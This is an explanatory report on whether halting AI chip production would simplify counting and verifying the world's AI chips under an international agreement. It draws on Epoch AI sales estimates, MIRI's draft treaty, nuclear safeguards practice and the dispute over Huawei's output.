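# Would a halt in chip production make the world's AI chips easier to count and verify under an international agreement?

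## The claim and what a count of AI chips would have to show

Proposals for international limits on artificial intelligence rely largely on computer chips. Developers train large AI models on thousands of specialized processors that run for months, so a government that knows where those processors are also knows, roughly, who could be training such a model. But factories keep making more chips, so any count of the world's AI chips is out of date by the time anyone finishes it, and a state that wanted to withhold some from the count could take them from new production as well as existing stock.

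A halt in chip production appears to solve the counting problem, because it would leave the world with a fixed stock that states could declare and inspectors could check. No such halt has happened, so any judgment about how much it would help inspectors is an inference from chip sales data, smuggling cases, published verification proposals and the history of arms control.

### What an AI chip is, and why agreements count them

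An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built to train and run AI models. It is tens to thousands of times faster at this work than an ordinary computer processor. Nvidia's H100 is the usual reference point, and Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend series do the same job. An H100 cost about $30,000 in mid-2025 and uses about as much power as an average American home, according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* That supplement appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI would lead to human extinction. AI chips are also fairly easy to recognize. *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, part of a draft treaty on the same website, cites their large amount of high-bandwidth memory (a fast kind that sits next to the processor) and their circuits for multiplying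 matrices.

Training also takes data and algorithms, but those are hard to restrict. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) argues that states can place verifiable controls on chips more easily because chips are physical objects.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants AI development halted, has drafted an agreement that shows how a chip count would help enforce a rule. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, monitoring those above 10²², and prohibiting clusters of more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. *Article V Chip Consolidation*, from the online draft treaty, gives the calculation behind the 16-chip limit. Sixteen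 H100s working at half their peak speed would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. At that speed, just under 400 H100s would reach the banned level in a month.

Four hundred chips is tiny compared with the more than 100,000 it took to train a cutting-edge model in 2025. A count that missed 5,000 chips might be good enough for an agreement aimed only at the largest training runs, but it would be a serious failure under MIRI's thresholds. The number of chips a count can safely miss also shrinks over time. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which better algorithms reduce the operations needed for a given level of capability by two-thirds each year. If that trend held, a job that needed 100,000 chips would need about 11,000 two years later. A halt in chip production would not stop algorithms from improving, which is one reason their draft restricts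 research as well as hardware.

A count needs two units because chips differ so much in power. Inspectors count individual chips, while rules about training concern computing capacity, which is commonly measured in H100-equivalents. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, calculates H100-equivalents by dividing the peak number of dense 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the same figure for the H100, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s make about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The ratio is based on chip specifications, and real performance can differ. It also doesn't measure how much work inspectors would have, since 2.3 million actual H100s would have the same nominal capacity as those TPUs, but inspectors would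 have more than twice as many chips to find.

### What could stop production

Governments that agreed on a halt could stop AI chip production more easily than most other industries, because they would have only a short list of sites to close or supervise. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, according to the draft treaty's figures, and probably only two or three of its plants support the process behind most AI chips. One Dutch firm, ASML, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines those plants depend on. Two or three companies dominate the production of high-bandwidth memory.

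A war or a blockade around Taiwan could also stop most production without an agreement. That would be a much worse starting point for a count, because nobody would have promised to declare anything and the states whose cooperation matters most might be on opposite sides of the conflict. The halt would also be incomplete. Samsung and Intel trail TSMC by perhaps a few years, and China's SMIC by more, but all three could go on making what they can. Even an agreed ban needs people watching factories, because some of the infrastructure that produces AI chips also produces chips for phones. The website's draft treaty would still require inspectors to confirm that a plant has closed or has switched to other products.

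### The claim and who has made it

Several authors have argued for parts of the claim. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) come closest to it in *How to Catch a GPU*, a study from the Existential Risk Observatory. They divide verification into keeping monitored chips under control, stopping new chips from escaping the system, and finding hidden ones. They reason that if an agreement controls all new chips, "detection is needed only at agreement entry", because no chips can reach an unmonitored site afterwards. They treat halting production as a worst-case fallback and expect that tracking each new chip would normally make a halt unnecessary.

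*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes the more limited claim that a ban on new chips "would run less of a risk of chips being diverted" than monitored production, though it would also forgo whatever good those chips might have done. The website also warns that continued production on the current path will make it harder to gather chips into monitored places. An April 2026 blog post, *Systematically Dismantle the AI Compute Supply Chain*, goes further and proposes eliminating both the factories and the chips. It makes the strongest claim about the existing stock, that "we know where the vast majority of AI chips are", because data centers need so much energy and cooling that they are hard to hide.

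None of these works argues the whole case, but a strong version is easy to reconstruct from them. Once production stops, the world total cannot rise. Most of that total sits in large data centers owned by a handful of companies. States declare those sites, and inspectors visit them, count the chips, and use cameras to make sure none leave. The search for undeclared chips happens once, against a fixed total, instead of starting again with every shipment.

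There is some reason to doubt the premise that the data centers are known. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of AI computing power at the end of 2025, but a company can own chips without the public knowing which building they are in. Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten report that 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips have a traceable corporate owner, while the sites in Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centers house only 15 percent of the total. The share that could be located is at least that high, because the catalogue covers only large facilities that researchers could confirm from permits, company documents and satellite images, and a company legally required to declare its chips could supply the addresses. At present, "we know where they are" mostly means that governments could find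 out if they asked.

### The stock balance

The whole problem fits in one line, with every term a number of chips:

**made − destroyed = declared + hidden**

"Made" covers every AI chip that factories have ever finished. "Destroyed" covers chips that were scrapped or broke beyond use. "Declared" covers chips that are listed in a declaration and are actually at the location given there. The rest are the hidden remainder, the working chips that no declaration lists and no inspector has seen. These include military stockpiles, but also chips left undeclared for innocent reasons, such as a university cluster whose owner never filed the form.

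Inspectors cannot observe the number of hidden chips, so they have to calculate it by subtracting the chips destroyed and the chips confirmed from the chips made. A halt keeps the number made from growing but does not reveal it. In an invented example, records suggest that factories made 1,000,000 chips, give or take 5 percent. Owners have destroyed between 30,000 and 50,000, and inspectors confirm exactly 930,000 at declared sites. The best estimate of the hidden remainder is then 30,000, but it could be anywhere from zero (the subtraction goes negative at the low end) to 90,000. Ten years after the halt, the range would be at least as wide, because past production would still be uncertain and so would the number of chips scrapped since.

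While factories run, the hidden remainder can grow if someone diverts a new chip before it reaches a monitored site or removes a declared chip from its site. After a halt, only the second is possible. If inspectors guard the declared sites well and insist on seeing chips destroyed before striking them off the list, the hidden remainder can never exceed what it was on the first day of the halt. This is Koopmanschap and Barten's point about agreement entry, and it is the strongest argument for the claim. But a government worried about a rival's secret project wants to know how large the remainder was on that first day, and stopping the factories gives it no new information about that.

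The equation also describes the world as a whole, but agreements bind individual states. For a single country, the left-hand side must also add imports and subtract exports, and a halt in production doesn't hold either constant. Chips can still cross borders, whether traded openly or smuggled in luggage, so one country's hidden remainder can grow while the world's stays the same.

### Correct and complete

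Nuclear inspectors, who have worked with this problem for decades, call a declaration correct if what it lists is really there and complete if it leaves nothing out. According to a training presentation by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear programs, checking correctness shows that no one has diverted declared material, and checking completeness gives confidence that no undeclared material exists.

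Suppose a state owns ten chips. It declares eight of them, all in one data center, and inspectors find all eight. The declaration is correct but incomplete. Now suppose it declares all ten, and inspectors find nine chips and a dummy board in the tenth slot. The declaration is complete but incorrect. A careful visit can catch the dummy board, but inspectors could return to the data center every week for years without learning of the two undeclared chips. To discover those, they need evidence from elsewhere, such as a sales ledger that shows ten deliveries or a tip from an employee. If the ledger only narrows the total to between eight and twelve, inspectors who find eight chips still can't tell whether any are missing from the declaration.

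IAEA inspections used to concentrate on declared facilities. After the agency uncovered Iraq's covert weapons program in 1991, its board reaffirmed in 1995 that inspections should test whether states' declarations are complete as well as correct, according to a U.S. Department of Energy timeline (2021). The agency gained new legal powers in 1997 but still does not promise certainty. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) uses the term "credible assurances" and states that absolute assurance is impossible. It also defines how much missing material matters. For plutonium, the threshold is 8 kilograms, roughly the amount at which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out. Chip agreements have no settled equivalent, and the candidates range from MIRI's 16 H100-equivalents to clusters thousands of times larger.

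A halt helps somewhat with correctness, because a state that has moved chips out of a declared site can no longer buy new ones to replace them. It could still borrow chips from another site during a visit, a trick the glossary lists for nuclear material. For completeness, a halt prevents future omissions but does nothing about existing ones.

### Factories were never the hardest part

Scher and Thiergart (2024) make the strongest observation against the claim in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They judge new cutting-edge chips "comparatively easier" to track, because fewer than 20 facilities fabricate them and inspectors could register each chip there and follow it to the data center where it will run. But millions of AI chips already existed when they wrote, and to their knowledge nobody had tracked them centrally; there were only public estimates, often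 very uncertain ones. New laws, sales records and the small number of manufacturers could help to locate "a significant fraction" of these chips, which is still well short of all of them.

So a halt would stop the flow of new chips, which inspectors have a workable plan to track, and leave them with the old chips, for which they mostly have no such plan. The benefit depends on what the halt replaces. It is large if nobody would otherwise track production, because every month of untracked shipments adds chips that someone will later have to find, but small if inspectors would otherwise be at the factory gate. Timing also matters. Epoch AI notes that growth has been so fast that the last two years of shipments make up a large majority of the world's AI computing power. Two years of factory tracking before a halt would therefore cover most of the computing power in the frozen stock, while a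 halt with no tracking before it would freeze a stock that nobody had registered.

In MIRI's draft, Scher and colleagues argue that old chips would still matter even if continued production made them a small share of the world's total, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. Fifty thousand hidden H100s can do the same training run whether the rest of the world has ten million chips or a hundred million. They therefore propose that intelligence agencies and police look for existing chips while the factories keep running under supervision. The book's website takes the same approach, with a ban on production only if monitoring the factories and preventing smuggling proved infeasible.

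## Deciding which chips count and on what date

Before inspectors can look for existing chips, governments have to agree on which chips count, the date of the count, and who reports them. Depending on those rules, a government could honestly report either 68,000 or 110,500 chips for the same country. A dishonest government would lobby for rules that left out the chips it wanted to keep.

### Which chips

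The simplest rule would count only accelerators built for data centers. A few companies sell them, mostly in bulk, to buyers who keep invoices. But "built for" is hard to define. Scher and colleagues define AI chips as circuits designed primarily for AI work, add that the term may also cover hardware that owners can repurpose, and leave the exact wording to a future annex. They admit that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips.

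Two current products show why it is hard to decide which chips count. Huawei's Ascend 950PR is a data-center accelerator, while Nvidia sells its RTX Pro 6000 for both workstations and servers. Epoch AI lists both at 2,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, with the same memory speed. A rule based on intended use would count Huawei's chip and might exempt Nvidia's. A rule based on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would probably exempt both, because Nvidia's chip doesn't use HBM and Huawei's probably uses a cheaper, slower type of memory. Huawei reportedly planned to ship 750,000 950PRs in 2026, about half of its estimated output for the year.

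A rule based on performance would count both. U.S. export law already uses a measure called total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. The H100 scores 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The other two each score about 2,000 × 4, or 8,000, which is about half the H100's score. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, exporters must also show that the total processing performance of the chips they send stays below half of what goes to U.S. customers.

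Performance rules have a drawback, which is that they also cover gaming computers. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) puts an H100 at 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so between 48 and 160 ordinary PCs would equal 16 H100s. Read literally, MIRI's draft could cover a large internet café. Shops have sold gaming cards to millions of people without recording who bought them, so inspectors will not find all the cards.

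The definition also determines which production has to stop. If an agreement covers powerful gaming cards but halts production only of data-center accelerators, the stock to be counted will keep growing.

### The threshold of 16 H100s

MIRI's draft avoids part of this problem by regulating clusters instead of individual chips. Scher and colleagues' definition covers any set of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity or more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory (the amount in 16 H100s), which states must declare. Chips belong to the same set if they share a site, have links between machines faster than 25 gigabits per second, or work together on a job.

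*Article II* of the version on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses only computing capacity. For some chips, the memory limit is much stricter than the capacity limit. An owner could keep 31 Ascend 950PRs under the capacity limit but only 10 under the memory limit, because each has 128 gigabytes of memory. Scher and colleagues added the memory limit to make it harder to spread a banned training run across many small clusters.

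They chose a limit of 16 chips mainly because that many would need two years to complete a banned training run. They also wanted to leave hobbyists alone, and very few individuals own $500,000 worth of chips. A lower limit would be harder to enforce. They think clusters of 100,000 chips are easy to find and clusters of 10,000 probably are too, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. They therefore already expect inspectors to struggle with a limit of 16, and they say it might have to drop to 8.

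A limit much higher than MIRI's 16 chips is safe only if the ban on research works, and that ban is probably harder to verify than a count of chips. One objection is that 16 is much too low, because the largest training runs of 2025 caused no catastrophe and 16 H100s would take about 1,000 years to repeat one. (Those runs used roughly 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and the estimate assumes the chips run at half their peak 8-bit speed.) But algorithms improve. If a negotiator allows for a tenfold improvement and wants such a run to take at least 50 years, the limit would be about 32 chips, only double MIRI's. At the historical rate that Scher and colleagues cite, a tenfold improvement takes about two years.

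Any threshold for declaring chips creates a problem for the stock balance, because chips in clusters too small to declare end up in the hidden remainder with the chips that someone is concealing. If 20,000 H100s sit legally in small clusters, inspectors will calculate a remainder of at least 20,000, and they can't tell from the arithmetic whether those chips belong to hundreds of startups or sit in one secret data center. Scher and colleagues considered requiring owners to register every loose chip but decided against it, partly because they don't expect many to be unaccounted for. A halt strengthens the case for registration, since owners would have to register only once and no new chips would keep arriving in shops.

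### Parts and unfinished chips

A packaging plant makes an AI chip by joining a logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). If the plants that make dies and memory close but the packaging plants stay open, the number of chips keeps rising until the parts run out.

Huawei's Ascend 910C, for example, takes two logic dies and eight 16-gigabyte memory stacks. The number of chips a store of parts can still produce is

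**share of packages that work × the smaller of (dies ÷ 2) and (stacks ÷ 8)**

Huawei has held large stocks of both dies and memory. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a report from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC in violation of export controls, and that China acquired 13 million foreign memory stacks. The dies are enough for about 1.45 million chips and the memory for about 1.6 million, before subtracting any lost to packaging failures.

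Epoch AI has estimated how much of the memory was left at the start of 2026. It assumes that Huawei received 80 percent of the stacks, or 10.4 million, and that 80 percent of packages work. Huawei's production through 2025 would have used about 7.6 million stacks, leaving 2.8 million, enough for 350,000 packages and 280,000 working chips. Epoch AI adds 150,000 chips because it assumes Huawei used some smuggled memory in 2025 in place of stacks from the store. So if every die and memory factory in the world had closed on January 1, 2026, Huawei might still have assembled 430,000 more chips, provided it had the dies. Other estimates of Huawei's output differ, but the store was clearly large enough to matter.

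Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its HBM stockpile during 2026, but outsiders can't confirm that it has. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year*, reported in late November that no Chinese company makes HBM in volume yet, while Huawei ships its own HBM without naming a source. Some of the stockpiled memory may also have spread to other owners. Stan (2026) writes in *HBM smuggling* that Huawei has reportedly told some clients to find their own memory. Rising prices give those clients good reason to hoard it. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) relays a Reuters report that Huawei raised the price of one Ascend card by 20 to 50 percent in two months as memory costs soared. A declaration that covered only Huawei's own warehouses could therefore miss a lot of HBM held elsewhere.

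The production rules in MIRI's draft cover memory, dies, packaging and assembly, and its register covers chips in clusters, but neither clearly requires a state to declare parts it acquired before the agreement. A separate list of dies and memory stacks would close that gap.

Finished chips that nobody is using are easier to define but easy to overlook, because unsold servers and spares draw no power and give off no heat. Their owner could still have them running within days. The draft's definition of a cluster covers chips whether or not they are switched on, and it counts broken chips as working until inspectors certify that they have been destroyed. The rule on broken chips is right, because reporting a chip as broken would otherwise be the easiest way to get it off the list.

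### The date

If factories stopped starting new silicon wafers, partly made chips would remain on the production line. Epoch AI assumes that a Huawei chip takes five months to make from the start of work on the wafer. If Nvidia's chips take about as long, the 5.9 million a year that Epoch AI estimates for 2026 would mean about 2.5 million in progress at once. An agreement has to specify whether a halt forbids only new wafers or also forbids finishing those already started. Letting companies finish them would avoid wasting those chips, but the total number of finished chips would keep growing for about five months after the halt.

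The date when states count their holdings matters even more, because people react to deadlines. On December 2, 2024, the United States announced controls on exports of HBM to China, with full compliance required by December 31. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between those dates, more than half of all the HBM China acquired. Announcing a counting date for a chip agreement would invite a similar rush to hide chips before that date.

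A better rule would set the counting date before the announcement. States would declare which chips they held on that date and which they hold now, and explain every difference. The drawback is that no inspector was present on the earlier date, so inspectors would have to reconstruct those holdings from sales and shipping records.

States can file their declarations after the date on which chips are counted. An article in MIRI's draft, by Scher and colleagues, gives states 120 days to register every covered cluster, but the draft's appendix puts clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents under monitoring on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the smallest covered ones only in the second year. The appendix's schedule is more realistic than the article's deadline, and the gap between them means that many early declarations will be incomplete even if no one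 cheats.

A halt clearly helps here because the stock would not keep growing during a two-year count. Inspectors could work slowly, as long as guards stopped anyone from moving the chips in the meantime.

### Which factories have stopped

A halt in Taiwan would end most of the world's chip production but leave China's running. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips in 2026, of which about 240,000 will use Chinese HBM and another 750,000 will use simpler memory that Chinese companies could supply. Huawei could therefore make nearly a million chips a year, or about 500,000 H100-equivalents, without stockpiled foreign memory. The 240,000 figure may be too high, because Downing reports that no Chinese company makes HBM in volume, but the other 750,000 chips don't depend on Chinese HBM.

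South Korea is a further complication because its companies make much of the world's HBM, and Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia takes about half of the global supply. If TSMC stopped making Nvidia's dies, that memory would need another buyer. Huawei is short of memory. Patel and colleagues estimated that Chinese factories could make enough dies for more than 5 million Ascend 910Cs in 2026 if memory were not the limit. Export controls forbid selling the memory to Huawei, but a halt that covered Taiwan and not Korea would make smuggling it more tempting and could raise Chinese production. The United States also has chip factories, including Intel's and a TSMC plant in Arizona.

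How much a partial halt helps depends on what the agreement is for. Half a million H100-equivalents a year is about 2 percent of the 23 million that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2026, so inspectors would have far less new computing power to follow. That is a big improvement for an agreement aimed only at the largest projects, but far from enough under MIRI's much lower limits. One country would still be adding chips, so inspectors would have to watch its factories, which a halt was supposed to make unnecessary. Governments whose supply had stopped would also have little reason to declare a fixed stock while a rival's kept growing.

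### Who declares

MIRI's draft makes each state responsible for the chips on its territory. This makes sense because that state's police can enter the buildings where the chips are kept. It also means that exactly one state declares each chip. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself.

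Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. If each country declares the chips on its territory, a chip in Malaysia that a Chinese developer rents would appear in Malaysia's declaration, and China's declaration would understate the computing power available to its developers. The world total would still be correct, but the gap matters a great deal to a government that wants to know what a rival can train.

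U.S. export rules cover owners and users as well as places. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export control bureau, confirmed in May that its license requirement covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China or certain other countries. The question arose because Chinese companies may have acquired advanced Nvidia chips without licenses through subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia (Quartz, 2026). Another BIS rule requires some exporters to list remote users in China and several other countries, along with users whose parent companies are based there.

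Counting chips by owner uses company purchase records, but the owner's government can't send police into a foreign data center, and shell companies can disguise the owner. Counting by user is worse because customers can change from hour to hour, so a country's total would keep changing even if chip production stopped completely.

The best arrangement is probably for the host state to declare each chip and name its owner and main renters. The owner's state would file a second list from company records, and inspectors would match the two lists by serial number to count each chip once. A chip that appeared only on the owner's list would be evidence that the host state's declaration was incomplete.

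### A sample declaration

Arvenia, an imaginary country, follows MIRI's threshold and also declares parts. Each of its workstation cards is equivalent to half an H100, as is each chip it could still assemble.

| What Arvenia has | Chips | H100-equivalents | Does Arvenia declare it? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| H100s in Arvenian companies' data centers | 60,000 | 60,000 | Yes |
| H100s in a foreign company's data center | 20,000 | 20,000 | Yes, naming the owner |
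| Unsold H100s in a warehouse | 3,000 | 3,000 | Yes |
| Broken H100s | 2,000 | 2,000 | Yes, until certified destruction |
| Workstation cards in large clusters | 4,000 | 2,000 | Yes |
| Workstation cards scattered across offices | 8,000 | 4,000 | No, below the threshold |
| H100s in small, separate groups | 1,500 | 1,500 | No, below the threshold |
| Chips it could assemble from stored parts | 12,000 | 6,000 | Yes, as parts |
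| H100s that an Arvenian company owns abroad | 8,000 | 8,000 | No, the host state does |

Arvenia declares, along with its parts, 89,000 chips, equal to 87,000 H100-equivalents. If the rules covered only accelerators installed in data centers and assigned them by owner, it would report 68,000. If they covered everything on its territory, including small groups of chips and chips it could still assemble, it would report 110,500.

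The parts list shows 40,000 dies and 120,000 memory stacks. Each chip needs two dies and eight stacks, so there is enough memory for 15,000 chips, of which 12,000 should work if the success rate is 80 percent. That leaves 10,000 dies without memory, so inspectors should watch for smuggled stacks.

Now suppose production of dies and memory has stopped, but Arvenia's packaging plant stays open. Six months later, the plant reports 4,000 new chips, and the stores have shrunk by 12,000 dies and 48,000 stacks. Those parts are enough for 6,000 packages, so inspectors should find 2,000 failed ones in the scrap. If they find only 1,000, then 1,000 packages are missing, and some of them may be working chips.

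## Estimating the total from sales and production records

Inspectors can check the 89,000 chips Arvenia declared, but they need an independent estimate of its stock to find out whether it left any out. For the world as a whole, they need the number of chips ever made, which is the first term in the stock balance. The most detailed public estimate is Epoch AI's sales database, which infers the number of chips sold from what chip companies earn.

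### From revenue to chips

Epoch AI has the best data on Nvidia, the largest seller, which reports its revenue from AI computing products every quarter. For each chip model, the calculation is

**chips sold = hardware revenue × the model's share of it ÷ average price**

Multiplying the result by the model's speed relative to an H100 gives H100-equivalents.

Nvidia's computing revenue was $102 billion in the year to January 2025. Epoch AI assumes that 95 to 99 percent of such revenue comes from hardware, or roughly $100 billion. Nvidia doesn't consistently report sales by model, but its comments to investors suggest that the H100 and its successor, the H200, brought in about 80 percent of that, or $80 billion. Prices are harder to determine because large buyers negotiate discounts and some pay for whole servers. Epoch AI estimates a price of $25,000 to $32,000 per chip for 2024. Dividing $80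 billion by those prices gives between 2.5 million and 3.2 million chips, so uncertainty about the price alone can change the estimate by 700,000 chips.

Outsiders have had one good chance to check the method against Nvidia's own figures. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that through October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million H100s and H200s and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips, excluding China. (His slide put Blackwell at 6 million because he counted the two pieces of silicon in each package separately.) Epoch AI's model estimates 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The two totals differ by only 2 percent, partly because the model's overcount of older chips offsets some of its undercount of newer ones. A Blackwell B200 has about 2.5 times the computing capacity of an H100, so the model underestimates total computing capacity by roughly 7 percent.

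Estimates for other companies rest on more assumptions. Google buys its TPUs through Broadcom, which reports its AI chip revenue but doesn't say how much comes from Google or what each TPU costs. Epoch AI estimates Google's share, then estimates the price from manufacturing costs and Broadcom's likely profit margin. For the TPUv7, the estimated price ranges from $9,800 to $14,700. Epoch AI has no revenue model for Huawei, so it combines other analysts' figures. In its data table notes, it calls the resulting ranges "relatively unprincipled" and warns against taking them too literally.

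Sales figures also miss chips that have been made but not sold, which the stock balance should include. Cambricon, a smaller Chinese chip designer, reported making 127,673 chips of all kinds in 2025 and selling 117,436, so about 10,000 were unsold. Epoch AI tries to count delivered chips, so its estimate leaves out those still in the makers' warehouses.

### The world total

Epoch AI puts cumulative sales through 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents, more than 10 million of them sold that year. The total is much higher now. Google's TPUs alone added 2 million in the third quarter (Somala and You 2026, *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*). The capacity sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year (Juniewicz and You 2026, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*). At that rate, 2026 would add at least 25 million H100-equivalents and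 bring the total to about 45 million. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, gives 2.6-fold growth in computing capacity over a year, which would take the 20 million to about 52 million. A halt in December 2026 would freeze a stock of very roughly 45 to 50 million H100-equivalents.

Most of Epoch AI's 90 percent intervals for particular chips and periods extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. If the same range applied to the total of 20 million, the true figure could be anywhere from 13 million to 30 million. That range is probably too wide, because errors on different chips partly cancel out and Nvidia, the company Epoch AI knows best, supplies more than 60 percent of the computing power. The database also has omissions, which don't cancel out in the same way. It leaves out several smaller chip designers, which Epoch AI thinks probably account for less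 than 10 percent of the world's stock, though that could still be as many as 2 million H100-equivalents. It also doesn't subtract chips that owners have scrapped.

The database's revisions are a better guide to its accuracy. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* (2026) announced a total of more than 15 million in January. Later that month, Epoch AI (2026) revised its assumptions about which TPUs Google was buying, which raised the estimate of TPU computing capacity by 36 percent but the number of TPUs by only 5 percent. In March, it cut its estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 chip from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after Amazon gave investors the lower figure. This correction removed more than 700,000 H100-equivalents. The earlier estimate was based on satellite images of Amazon's data centers and guesses about what share of the chips they held, and Epoch AI had been "relatively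 confident" that the true number was above 2 million.

In April, Epoch AI (2026) found a double count in a related database that divides the world's chips among their owners. The database gives each large company an estimated share and puts the rest under "Other". Epoch AI had given Oracle's Nvidia chips their own entry without properly subtracting them from "Other". This accidental double count inflated the total by around 1 million H100-equivalents, or about 5 percent. The sales database was unaffected, and the correction brought the two totals into line.

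Another correction shows how much the estimates depend on what companies choose to disclose. Epoch AI discovered that its code had been using higher Nvidia prices than intended. Fixing the bug raised the estimate of H100s and H200s above what Nvidia appeared, from its disclosure, to have sold. Epoch AI then raised its price assumptions, which brought the total back close to where it had been before the fix. The adjustment was sensible if Nvidia's figure is right, but it means that the close match between the two numbers is no longer independent evidence for either. A government that suspected Nvidia of hiding sales would learn little from the match.

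### The dispute over Huawei

Outsiders disagree far more about Huawei. Its main AI chips in 2025 were the Ascend 910B and the 910C, which is about twice as powerful. Epoch AI collected these estimates of that year's output:

| Who made the estimate | 910B | 910C | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| U.S. Commerce Department | no split | no split | 200,000 |
| Bloomberg | not given | 300,000 | not given |
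| Bernstein, an investment research firm | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 |
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 |
| Epoch AI's own best estimate | 200,000 | 600,000 | 800,000 |

The highest total is four times the lowest. The last two rows are not independent, because Epoch AI relied on SemiAnalysis's more detailed work for the 910C. Epoch AI suspects that the Commerce Department counted only chips made entirely within China's supply chain, which would exclude those containing Huawei's large stock of TSMC dies. If so, the figures differ partly because they define Chinese production differently, and both could be roughly right.

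Chris McGuire, a former U.S. national security official, gives the government's number more credit. In *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, he says there is probably good reason for a figure the government chose to publish, and that Bloomberg's 300,000 is in the same range. He also explains why outsiders can't settle the matter. Huawei's output depends on what share of China's advanced chipmaking capacity goes to AI instead of phones, what share of the dies work, and what share survive packaging. For a scenario set in 2027, he tries 50, 30 and 75 percent for these shares, then 25, 10 and 50 percent. About 11 percent of the potential output becomes finished AI chips under the first set of assumptions and just over 1 percent under the second, a ninefold difference between assumptions he considers plausible.

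The people making these estimates also have a stake in the results. McGuire argues that once the US government began to consider allowing exports of chips slightly better than China's best, American chip companies had a reason to exaggerate what Huawei could do. The Commerce Department might prefer a low figure, which would suggest that its export controls are working.

### What better records would add

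Factory records would replace many of these assumptions with measurements. A plant records how many wafers it started, how many dies passed testing and how many packages it scrapped. Inspectors could check these figures against records from its suppliers and customers, comparing the dies a foundry shipped, the memory stacks a supplier delivered, the packages an assembly plant finished and the chips a seller invoiced. To hide 50,000 finished chips, a company would have to make all of those records agree.

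Chips would be easiest to hide by reporting them as scrap. If a packaging plant starts a million chips and reports that 90 percent work when the true figure is 95 percent, it has 50,000 working chips recorded as scrap, and its die and memory orders still match the number of chips it started. To catch this, inspectors would have to count the scrap, as in Arvenia, or measure the plant's success rate themselves.

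Epoch AI estimates how much of the world's advanced chipmaking, packaging and memory capacity goes to Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. Those estimates provide a rough check on sales figures, but they don't cover Huawei, where a check would be most useful. The problem could get worse as Huawei becomes more self-sufficient. Analysts could estimate how many dies it obtained from TSMC and how much memory it bought from Korea because those suppliers are outside China. If Huawei's future chips use only Chinese parts, all the records will be under the Chinese government's jurisdiction.

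With serial numbers, inspectors could identify which chips were missing as well as how many. If Nvidia's shipping list contains 100,000 chips for a country and inspectors find 97,000 of them, they would have the serial numbers of the 3,000 missing chips and the name of the buyer who last had each one.

Customs records are useful mainly because two governments record the same shipment. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, a gap that may reflect smuggling. But customs records are a poor way to count chips. The American Enterprise Institute's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) calculates that the United States must import, on net, about 15 percent of the world's chip production to meet its needs. World chip exports were about $800 billion in 2023, but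 the United States reported importing only $40 billion. Many of the missing chips probably arrived inside finished products, which customs officers don't classify as chips. The UN data also treat Hong Kong as separate from China, so a chip that passes through Hong Kong can be counted as an export twice.

### Why a rival might not believe the records

If Nvidia gave Chinese inspectors its complete sales ledger, they could not easily rule out a second ledger for sales to the U.S. military. American inspectors would have the same worry about Huawei. Financial audits offer some reassurance, but auditors of public companies watch mostly for executives who invent sales to impress investors, whereas a company helping its government cheat on a chip agreement would leave sales out.

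Official totals can be hard to interpret even when nobody is lying. A reader's comment on ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cites a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second). That equals about 1.6 million H100s if the figure refers to 16-bit operations, or 0.8 million if it refers to 8-bit ones.

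Company records from before anyone proposed an agreement deserve more trust, because nobody had a reason to falsify them for inspectors. Records held by foreign suppliers deserve even more. Nvidia relies on companies in Taiwan and South Korea, so an American scheme to hide Nvidia chips would need help from abroad. This might not reassure China much, since Taiwan and South Korea both depend on the United States for their security.

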